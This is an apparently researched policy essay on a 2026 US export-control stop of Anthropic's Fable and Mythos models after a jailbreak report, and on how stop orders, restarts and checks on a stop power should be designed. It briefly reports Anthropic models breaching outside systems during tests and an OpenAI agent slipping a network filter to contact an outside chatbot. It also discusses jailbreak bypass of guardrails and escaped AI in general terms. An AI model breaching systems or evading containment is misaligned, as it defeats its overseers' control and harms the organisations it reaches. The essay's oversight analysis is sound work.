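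A user's nationality was a poor guide to whether they were dangerous. An American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could, and most foreign users wanted help with ordinary work. The government could instead have ordered Anthropic to tighten its classifiers immediately. That might have blocked most programming requests for a few days, but it would hardly have affected people who used Fable for tasks such as translating letters.

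### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, a former White House AI official who still advised the administration, gave the fullest public account of the government's case. Mowshowitz reproduces it on his blog, thezvi. Sacks argued that Fable was Mythos behind guardrails, so a failure of the guardrails would expose hacking abilities that Anthropic had described as dangerous. He wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated such a failure, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the government's request to fix it or withdraw the model.

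Officials had some support for this view. They had the National Security Agency look at Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof", according to *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a Politico report. One official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours". A person close to Anthropic replied that nobody had begged or even asked, and that the government had set a 90-minute deadline without giving details of the threat.

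These accounts overlap more than they seem to. A deadline set at 1 p.m. would have expired at 2:30, nearly three hours before the letter arrived, leaving time for the three calls with Amodei that Politico describes. He disputed the danger, asked for more time and information, and did not commit to withdrawing the model. The officials could reasonably call that a refusal, while Amodei could equally reasonably think he was asking for the evidence behind an ultimatum.

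Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of little more than asking Fable to read some software and fix its flaws. It later tested other models on the same material, and less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what was in it.

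Anthropic's comparison is the best public evidence on either side, because anyone with Amazon's report could repeat it. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. The comparison also covers only what Amazon's researchers had got Fable to do, not what an attacker might have achieved with more time. Mowshowitz points out that the UK's AI Security Institute had already found a substantial jailbreak and reported progress towards a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of abilities. That seems a better reason for caution than Amazon's finding, although Sacks didn't mention it.

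The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Herrera and Nolan describe a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable's release. Others suspected that the order was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, but Sacks denied this. Judge Lin has since found that the measures in that earlier dispute were unlawful retaliation, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. An operator that doesn't know all the reasons for a stop will struggle to meet the conditions for a restart.

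### Whether using a model remotely is an export

Export law let the Commerce Department act quickly. Its export control bureau can use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence, without consulting the public first. Rozenshtein notes that the bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. It is uncertain whether Anthropic exports anything when a Fable user sends text to its servers and receives text back, since nothing physically leaves the country as a chip does.

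The government's case is strongest for the model weights, which are the technology itself. The law treats the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country, and letting a foreign employee handle the weights at Anthropic's office may well count as one. But the weights never reach Anthropic's customers, so a control on weights alone would have affected almost none of Fable's users.

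To cover those users, the government could argue that the model's answers are exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The government could also point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a vast number of questions. Anthropic has itself warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way. The government might then say that access to a model's answers is close to access to the model, if enough answers can reproduce much of it.

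The Harvard Law Review essay argues that this is a stretch. A deemed export requires a "release", and the bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. The regulations also exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The possibility of distilling a model from its answers should presumably be treated the same way. Lutnick also restricted the two models as a whole, without identifying any dangerous answers or the controlled items they would help build.

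The House also seems to have thought the law had a gap. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill would have been largely unnecessary if existing rules already covered them. The regulation Lutnick cited also fit his order poorly, because it concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, while his order applied to Canadians and Britons too.

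On these arguments, the department probably had authority over the weights but a weak legal case for restricting access by ordinary users, particularly foreigners inside the United States. Free speech law might also have weakened its case, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

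Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of challenging the order in court. A stop order can therefore work even when its legal basis is doubtful, if disobeying it could bring criminal charges. A large developer might find it cheaper to pay the AI Kill Switch Act's fines than to obey, but few executives would risk prison. A law that relies on criminal penalties needs to provide a very quick appeal, because operators will seldom dare to disobey a bad order.

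### What ended the stop

Anthropic's technical staff had arrived in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday. According to press accounts, officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many security experts doubt any developer can provide. Soon after the order, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic could fix one particular jailbreak within days but could never guarantee that nobody would find another.

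The settlement that ended the stop relied on the narrower kind of fix, a new classifier that Anthropic trained to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says that the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also rejects harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, which leaves it unclear why the old ones had justified a worldwide withdrawal.

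A 99% blocking rate is less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic also monitors its users for patterns of misuse, so the true risk may be much lower. Still, a test before a restart should measure how often a persistent attacker succeeds as well as how often a single attempt is blocked.

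The government restored access in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that the organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5 without a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Fable stayed under the controls and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. All the approved organisations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

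The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after the Commerce Department reviewed its security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day and was due to follow on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

Mythos had fewer safeguards than Fable but came back first. Anthropic knew who would be using Mythos, whereas almost anyone could open an account and use Fable. Restoring access by type of user makes sense as long as somebody has vetted the users properly.

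Anthropic also promised to give government officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report significant jailbreaks quickly, and provide computing power for government research. Lutnick's letter of 26 June mentioned a commitment to work on standards and releases, though it is unclear whether he had demanded one. Early access and quick reporting at least relate to the fault, but free computing for research doesn't. If the holder of a stop power could demand such unrelated things in return for a restart, it would have much more power than the original order gave it.

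### Conditions for a restart

The restart worked reasonably well, given that officials and engineers had to improvise it. A law could make the next one faster and fairer. It should start by requiring the stop order to describe the fault and set a test that the operator can pass. One such test might be that ten experts, each given three days, cannot use the technique in question to produce a working attack. No operator could pass a test requiring that nobody can bypass the safeguards.

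Anthropic has started drafting a scoring system for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, which could help set such a test. It would consider how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low for added ability, however easy it was to use. A holder could apply the same scores when ordering a stop and when lifting it, but the companies shouldn't decide which score is high enough for a stop.

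CAISI is a sensible choice of tester because it has access to the models and knows the subject. But it belongs to the department that ordered the stop, and its staff might find it awkward to report that their Secretary had made a mistake. Someone outside the department should repeat the most important tests. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable before its release and could have repeated them in June.

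Access could then return in four stages:

| Stage | Who may use the model | What somebody must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Named engineers and testers of any nationality | The operator can keep everyone else out |
| Limited return | Vetted organisations | The reported fault and close variations of it fail repeated independent tests |
| General return | The public, through the operator's own service | Hired attackers have found no serious new route, and the rate of wrongly blocked requests is tolerable |
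| Full return | Customers of cloud companies and other resellers | The repair and the stop controls work on those companies' machines too |

Hired attackers matter because vetted organisations have little reason to attack a model they rely on. Without them, a week without incidents in the second stage would prove very little. If the attackers find something serious, the holder can return access to the previous stage without shutting everything down again.

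Each stage also needs a deadline for the holder's decision. In June, Anthropic waited 14 days for the limited return of Mythos and another four days for the government to lift the remaining controls. No rule set either period, and Lutnick could have taken months.

### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through similar stages without a stop order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government asked OpenAI to limit the model's release to vetted partners. On 26 June, the day Mythos returned to limited release, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had released the model generally by 9 July. Perez finds that the delay was based on voluntary testing agreements, which date back to a memorandum OpenAI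 signed in August 2024.

Delaying a release does much less damage than withdrawing a model. Nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6, so the delay cost OpenAI sales but didn't interrupt anyone's work. OpenAI also kept the formal power to release the model, and could have stopped cooperating without breaking a licence requirement.

In practice, OpenAI may not have felt very free to refuse. Two weeks earlier, the government had forced Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, to withdraw two models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. An unnamed official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. OpenAI complied under protest and said such reviews were not sustainable.

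A request backed by that kind of threat gives the government most of the benefits of a veto over release, with fewer of the obligations. The government doesn't have to cite a law, say what would satisfy it or reply by a certain date. A company that challenged the request in court would also have trouble identifying a decision for the judge to overturn. A law with a short, reviewable veto would sound stricter but would probably treat developers better than this informal arrangement.

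### Pauses the companies chose themselves

Between July and September, OpenAI and Anthropic also stopped some of their own work, mostly training and testing that customers never saw. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for success. Axios reported in August that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

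Anthropic had a similar reason to be careful, since its models had breached three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and would also pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.

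These pauses show why operators should keep the power to stop their own systems. The companies could choose exactly which work to halt, and they didn't need evidence that would satisfy a judge. They could also act on internal systems, which the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover. The pauses put them at a disadvantage, because competitors could carry on training.

But each company also decided for itself when to resume. OpenAI said in September that it would restart once it was confident in its additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI can judge. It restarted the tests too early in July, which is some reason to want a second opinion. Before the tests resumed, an independent tester could have asked for evidence that the agents' route to the internet was closed.

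## Checking the holder of the reserved powers

Any holder of a reserved power can use it for bad reasons, including an independent tester who can delay a restart. Most rules that discourage needless stops also make a holder more likely to miss a real danger, so a designer should know which failure each rule addresses before adding it.

### How a holder can fail

A holder might stop a system because of who owns it, for example if a minister wants to punish a critic or a cloud company wants to hurt a rival. The June suspension raised this suspicion. Rozenshtein noted three days after the order that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Hegseth, who was still fighting Anthropic in court, publicly celebrated the order. This doesn't prove a vindictive motive, since Hegseth didn't issue the order and the government asked OpenAI to hold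 back GPT-5.6 later that month. But officials could have removed much of the suspicion by explaining why they treated the other models differently.

A holder may also stop systems too readily, because the public blames it for disasters and hardly notices what is lost when a system is stopped. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse the bill's power than to end an emergency with it. He also expects companies to settle for the government's standard instead of competing on safety. There is very little evidence to test his prediction of misuse. The June order fits it fairly well, but that is one case, and according to Rozenshtein it was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

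The holder of the reserved powers can also fail in the opposite way, by never daring to stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator, which worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. FINMA said afterwards that it also needed stronger powers, so timidity may be only part of the explanation.

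When a holder never orders a stop, it is hard to tell whether it was too timid or whether no stop was needed. Suppose a holder receives 40 warnings in a year and orders no stops. If each warning independently had a 5% chance of justifying a stop, there is a 13% chance that none of them did. With 100 such warnings, the chance is below 1%. An outsider can make this calculation only if the holder records the warnings it decided not to act on.

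A captured holder sides with the company it supervises. American regulators let Boeing check much of its own work on the 737 MAX, and two crashes killed 346 people. Enron paid its auditor millions, and the auditor signed its accounts. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They would have an independent body pay evaluators from a pool funded by all the participating laboratories. No contributor could provide more than 20% of that body's own funding, so it would need at least five contributors. There are only about five frontier laboratories, so investors would have to contribute too. Otherwise, one laboratory could wreck the body's budget by leaving.

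The UN's scientific panel on AI lists a different option, regulatory markets, in which companies buy oversight from private supervisors licensed by governments. This could bring in expertise quickly, but companies would again choose whom to pay, and a supervisor known for stopping things might find few customers.

Finally, a holder can threaten a stop to get something else. While its models were off, Anthropic promised free computing for government research, which at least looks like a concession of this kind. Such threats are hard to police because the holder may never issue an order that a court could examine.

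### What each check prevents

Seven checks could limit these failures, and few of them need to delay the first hours of a stop.

| Check | Failure it mainly addresses | Delay before a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Stops aimed at a critic or rival; unrelated demands | Minutes, if fuller reasons can follow |
| Second approval | Needless stops and personal grudges | Half an hour or more |
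| Automatic expiry | Needless stops that nobody dares to lift | None |
| Fast court review | Unlawful or poorly supported stops | None, if the order stays in force meanwhile |
| Reports to the legislature | Never stopping, capture and threats | None |
| Compensation | Stopping too readily | None directly, but officials may hesitate |
| Equal treatment of comparable models | Stops aimed at a critic or rival | Days if the comparison comes first, none if it follows |

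Written reasons should identify the fault, the evidence, the narrower measures that the holder rejected and what would end the stop. An official can give plausible reasons for a bad decision, but a court or tester can then check them. Stating what would end the stop also makes bargaining harder, because a demand for free computing, for example, would clearly have nothing to do with fixing a faulty classifier. To deal with threats to stop a model, a law could require officials to record any request that mentions this power, and let the company appeal the request as if it were an order.

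A second approval only works if the second person can refuse. Broadband Breakfast reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult Commerce and intelligence officials before issuing an order, but consultation doesn't let those officials block it. Requiring their approval would delay the order, and at Knight Capital's rate of loss, a 30-minute delay would have cost $300 million. The company may already have its own delay. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI told 31 members of Congress that its staff get half an hour to verify an alert. A sensible compromise is to let one official stop a system for six hours and require a second official's approval to keep it stopped longer.

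The bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would require the Secretary to report to Congress on each order, including the determination behind it, the actions ordered and the company affected. The clause requires the report "upon an order" but sets no number of days. Because it covers only orders the Secretary issues, the Secretary would not have to report ignoring good warnings or getting a company to act through an informal request by telephone. An annual count of warnings, refusals and informal requests would cover both omissions, and the secret details could go to a closed committee.

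Compensation for wrongful stops is the check most likely to backfire. An agency that had to pay from its own budget would stop fewer harmless systems but also hesitate over dangerous ones. Replacing all of Anthropic's revenue for 18 days, at the annual rate reported in August, would cost about $3.2 billion. Paying from a central fund would protect companies and their customers while making the agency less hesitant, but it would also do less to discourage careless orders. Either way, the payment should depend on what the official knew at the time, because an order based on good evidence can be reasonable even if the danger turns out not to be real.

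Stopping every similar model at once would multiply the damage of a mistaken order. To treat similar models equally, the holder could instead stop one immediately and have testers try the same attack on its closest competitors within a few days. If those models fail in the same way, the holder should restrict them too, lift the original order or explain why it is treating them differently. It may well have a good reason, such as that a competitor serves only vetted customers.

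### Sixty days or seventy-two hours

Court review protects a company much less if the service stays off while the judges deliberate. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company has 60 days to ask for review, and the judges have no deadline to rule. The timeline below assumes that the company first petitions the Secretary at the last permitted moment, goes to court the day after losing, and gets a ruling in just over seven weeks. The right-hand column shows an alternative where the order expires after 72 hours unless the government asks a judge to extend it, and the judge must decide by day 7.

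| Time since the order | AI Kill Switch Act | 72-hour expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday noon | Model stops | Model stops |
| Wednesday noon | Company petitions the Secretary | Government prepares its evidence |
| Thursday noon | Model still off | Order lapses unless the government has applied to a judge |
| Day 7 | Secretary rejects the petition, or it fails for lack of an answer | Order lapses unless the judge has extended it |
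| Day 8 | Company goes to court | Model is running, or a judge has found good reason to keep it off |
| Day 60 | Court rules for the company | |

If the model earns $5 million a day, a needless stop costs $300 million over 60 days but $15 million over three. The stop also hurts customers. The hospital that can sort only 200 of its 600 daily scans by hand would have 1,200 unsorted scans after three days and 24,000 after 60, and overturning the stop on day 60 would not clear that backlog.

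A 72-hour limit also shifts the burden of acting to the official, who under the bill can keep a system off by doing nothing. To keep it off for longer, the official would have to gather evidence and defend that evidence, which is a useful test of how seriously the government takes the danger.

The drawback of expiry is that a dangerous system might restart because the government missed a deadline or a judge made a mistake. Suppose there are ten needless shutdown orders for every justified one. Lifting each needless order on day 3 instead of day 60 would save $285 million, or $2.85 billion for all ten. If restarting a dangerous system does $20 billion of damage, expiry is worthwhile unless it restarts more than 14% of the systems that should have stayed off. If judges defer to the government and keep half of the needless orders in force until day 60, the limit falls to about 7%.

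A 72-hour order would have expired at 5:21 p.m. on Monday 15 June. To keep Anthropic's models off for longer, officials would have had to apply by then and show a judge their evidence of the jailbreak, which Anthropic says it had received only verbally. The models might have come back two weeks earlier, or Anthropic might at least have learned what it had to fix. But the 72 hours would have included a weekend, so the law would need a judge on duty at all hours. It should also forbid a second order about the same fault without new evidence, so that an official could not renew the stop every three days.

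Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar, a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. Experts on such a body might understand the evidence faster than a judge would, but someone would have to set the body up first, and judges have more experience ruling against the government.

A judge on duty could also help the government. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI system quickly enough. If companies don't cooperate, the realistic route to a shutdown is through the courts. Cutting the power might not work anyway, because in two recent cases backup supplies kept data centres running when they lost their grid connection.

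### Whether anyone should have the power

Klaassen and Frazier ask who, "if anyone", should be allowed to shut down AI. They note that six in ten American adults see at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and that half want development paused. Yet they find lawmakers' plans for kill switches "dangerously unclear" about who would hold them, what they would cover and what would justify using them.

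If the law doesn't make clear who holds the power, several agencies may wait for one another. If it doesn't specify what to shut off, an official may shut off far too much, and if it doesn't define when a stop is justified, an official can use one against a critic. The AI Kill Switch Act handles the first two questions much better than the third, because its definition of losing control is so broad.

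Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports giving the government such a power. According to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*, he wants third parties to test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The government could then "block or deter deployment" of any model that poses unacceptable risks. Rozenshtein quotes another part of the essay, in which Amodei asks for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

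Amodei opens that essay by comparing political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*. Two days later, the Commerce Department got his company's models withdrawn in an evening, which suggests that quick government action can be a concern too.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. They would be partly right, because a large laboratory can absorb the cost of testing more easily than a small one. But the blocking power would also apply to Anthropic's own models, which are among the most likely to be dangerous enough to block.

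Amodei's requirement for third-party evidence could protect well against favouritism, as long as the third party has nothing to gain. In June the evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also competes with it. A competitor may well be the first to find a real fault, so the government shouldn't ignore its report, but somebody neutral should repeat the test before an order lasts more than a few days.

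The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, is more concerned with whether a shutdown would work. President Trump told Fox Business in April 2026 that "there should be" a kill switch or similar safeguard. In *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026), Anthony Aguirre agrees, and argues that software protections alone won't be enough for highly superhuman AI, which he thinks nobody should build. He wants the switch built into the hardware. AI chips already have security features like those that let people shut down a lost iPhone remotely, and Aguirre says his institute has built a prototype using this approach.

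Aguirre doesn't discuss who would operate the switch. This question matters more as the switch becomes more effective. A company can contest, delay or refuse an abusive written order, but once its chips have stopped it can only object. A hardware switch therefore needs checks that apply before anyone uses it, such as a second approval, and can't rely on an appeal afterwards.

These positions are easier to combine than they first appear. Aguirre wants the technical capacity to stop a model, Amodei wants the government to have the authority to stop one, and Klaassen and Frazier identify the limits that lawmakers have left vague. The real disagreement is with people like Thierer, over whether courts and legislators would restrain an official who claimed that national security was at stake. Judge Lin ruled against the government in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, which is some reason for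 optimism. But Anthropic negotiated over the June order instead of testing it in court, and courts can do little to protect companies that are afraid to sue.

### Users outside the United States

People outside the United States had even less protection in June. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argues that the suspension taught allied governments that Washington can use access to AI as a tool of foreign policy, immediately and worldwide, and that nobody abroad has any meaningful recourse. Britain, like the United States, had reviewed Fable 5 before its release, but it had no say in the withdrawal. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American.

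American officials also give little weight to foreign losses. The security agency in the earlier example weighed only a tenth of the losses from a shutdown and acted at a 0.1% risk of disaster. If half the losses fall on foreigners whose complaints never reach the agency, it weighs only a twentieth, and the threshold drops to 0.05%. The agency will therefore switch off a model more readily when a larger share of the model's customers live abroad.

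Moving the servers to Europe wouldn't have solved this, because the June order depended on the user's nationality, not on where the model ran. A foreign hospital could sign up with a second American developer as a backup, but the same official could stop both. The hospital could also run an open-weight model on its own computers. Rostoum expects Chinese models, many of which have fewer guardrails than Fable, to match Fable's abilities within months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, which appeals to a foreign hospital and worries the holder of a stop power. Every abrupt stop of an American model gives foreign customers another reason to switch to an open-weight one.

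European proposals since June have focused on coping with a crisis. In September, a Senior Expert Council including the economist Philippe Aghion, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio published a strategy for Europe. The council made resilience to AI crises one of five urgent objectives and asked the EU to lead in assurance technology, meaning tools for checking AI systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues connect the resilience objective to the July break-in rather than the June suspension, but a hospital that can manage without a model for a week could cope with either. Later that month, heads of state issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*.

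A government can build resilience by itself, but getting a say over an American order is harder because it requires American consent. The United States could still give allies some protection with little risk to its own security, for instance by admitting foreign hospitals and banks to the list of vetted users and letting them ask the duty judge for an exception. A 72-hour expiry would help them without a treaty, because a needless order would lapse for foreigners and Americans at the same time.

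### The Rosenbacke test

Rosenbacke and colleagues offer a quick way to judge whether anyone really has the power to stop an AI system. They put three questions to everyone who builds, funds, regulates or deploys frontier systems: who inside the organisation can say no, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. An adequate answer has to contain four things:

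- The name of the person who owns the decision. A committee or job title isn't enough.
- The date when the arrangement took effect or will take effect.
- A number that somebody else can measure, such as how many decisions changed after a challenge.
- A stop that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation. If neither has happened, the organisation should admit it.

They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because many stops may mean either that a supervisor is alert or that the company's other controls are poor. They think the best sign of control is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge, because it shows that objections had an effect before anyone needed to stop anything.

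Naming a person also has a drawback, because someone who fears personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. For an official with a stop power, the easiest choice to defend is often to stop. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore judge whether the person weighed the evidence properly, regardless of the outcome.

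To show that their approach isn't new, they collected fifty older mechanisms, including football referees, quarantine, the veto of the Roman tribunes and the two keys of a missile crew. They labelled each one by the part of their argument it illustrates. Fourteen illustrate the question about saying no from inside, thirteen the question about outside checks, ten the pace of checking, and five why answers should be public. The other eight illustrate the whole argument.

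Rosenbacke and colleagues mainly find that almost every mechanism began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. The evidence for this is weak, though if true it would encourage a laboratory thinking of going first. They chose and labelled the examples themselves, and the labels don't record how each mechanism began. At least two of the fifty needed agreement from the start. The United States and the Soviet Union had to sign a treaty before either could inspect the other's missile sites, and central banks and supervisors from many countries negotiated the modern rules on bank capital. The list also can't show how often similar ideas failed and disappeared. Rosenbacke and colleagues call the examples illustrative, not evidence that the mechanisms would work for AI. They also disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions.

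The test doesn't depend on that history, and it gives a surprising result for the Commerce Department's power to stop a model by letter. The decision had a named owner, Lutnick, and a date, 12 June 2026. Outsiders can count one order, two models and 18 days, but not how many officials objected beforehand. The stop worked, since customers worldwide lost access to the models. By this standard, the department did far better than the laboratories' embedded evaluators, who have no power to stop anything.

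Yet the same order had no end date, didn't specify what Anthropic had to fix and bypassed the usual review by other departments. The test can show that somebody is able to stop a system, but not that they will do so fairly. Rosenbacke and colleagues postpone the detailed rules for a supervisor with a stop power, such as a fast appeal and a record of its decisions not to act.

Anyone using the test on a holder should therefore also ask how many of its orders a reviewer has overturned and how many serious warnings it has decided not to act on. The first number is apparently zero for the Commerce Department, because the government lifted the June order before any court had ruled on it. Nobody outside the government seems to know the second number.
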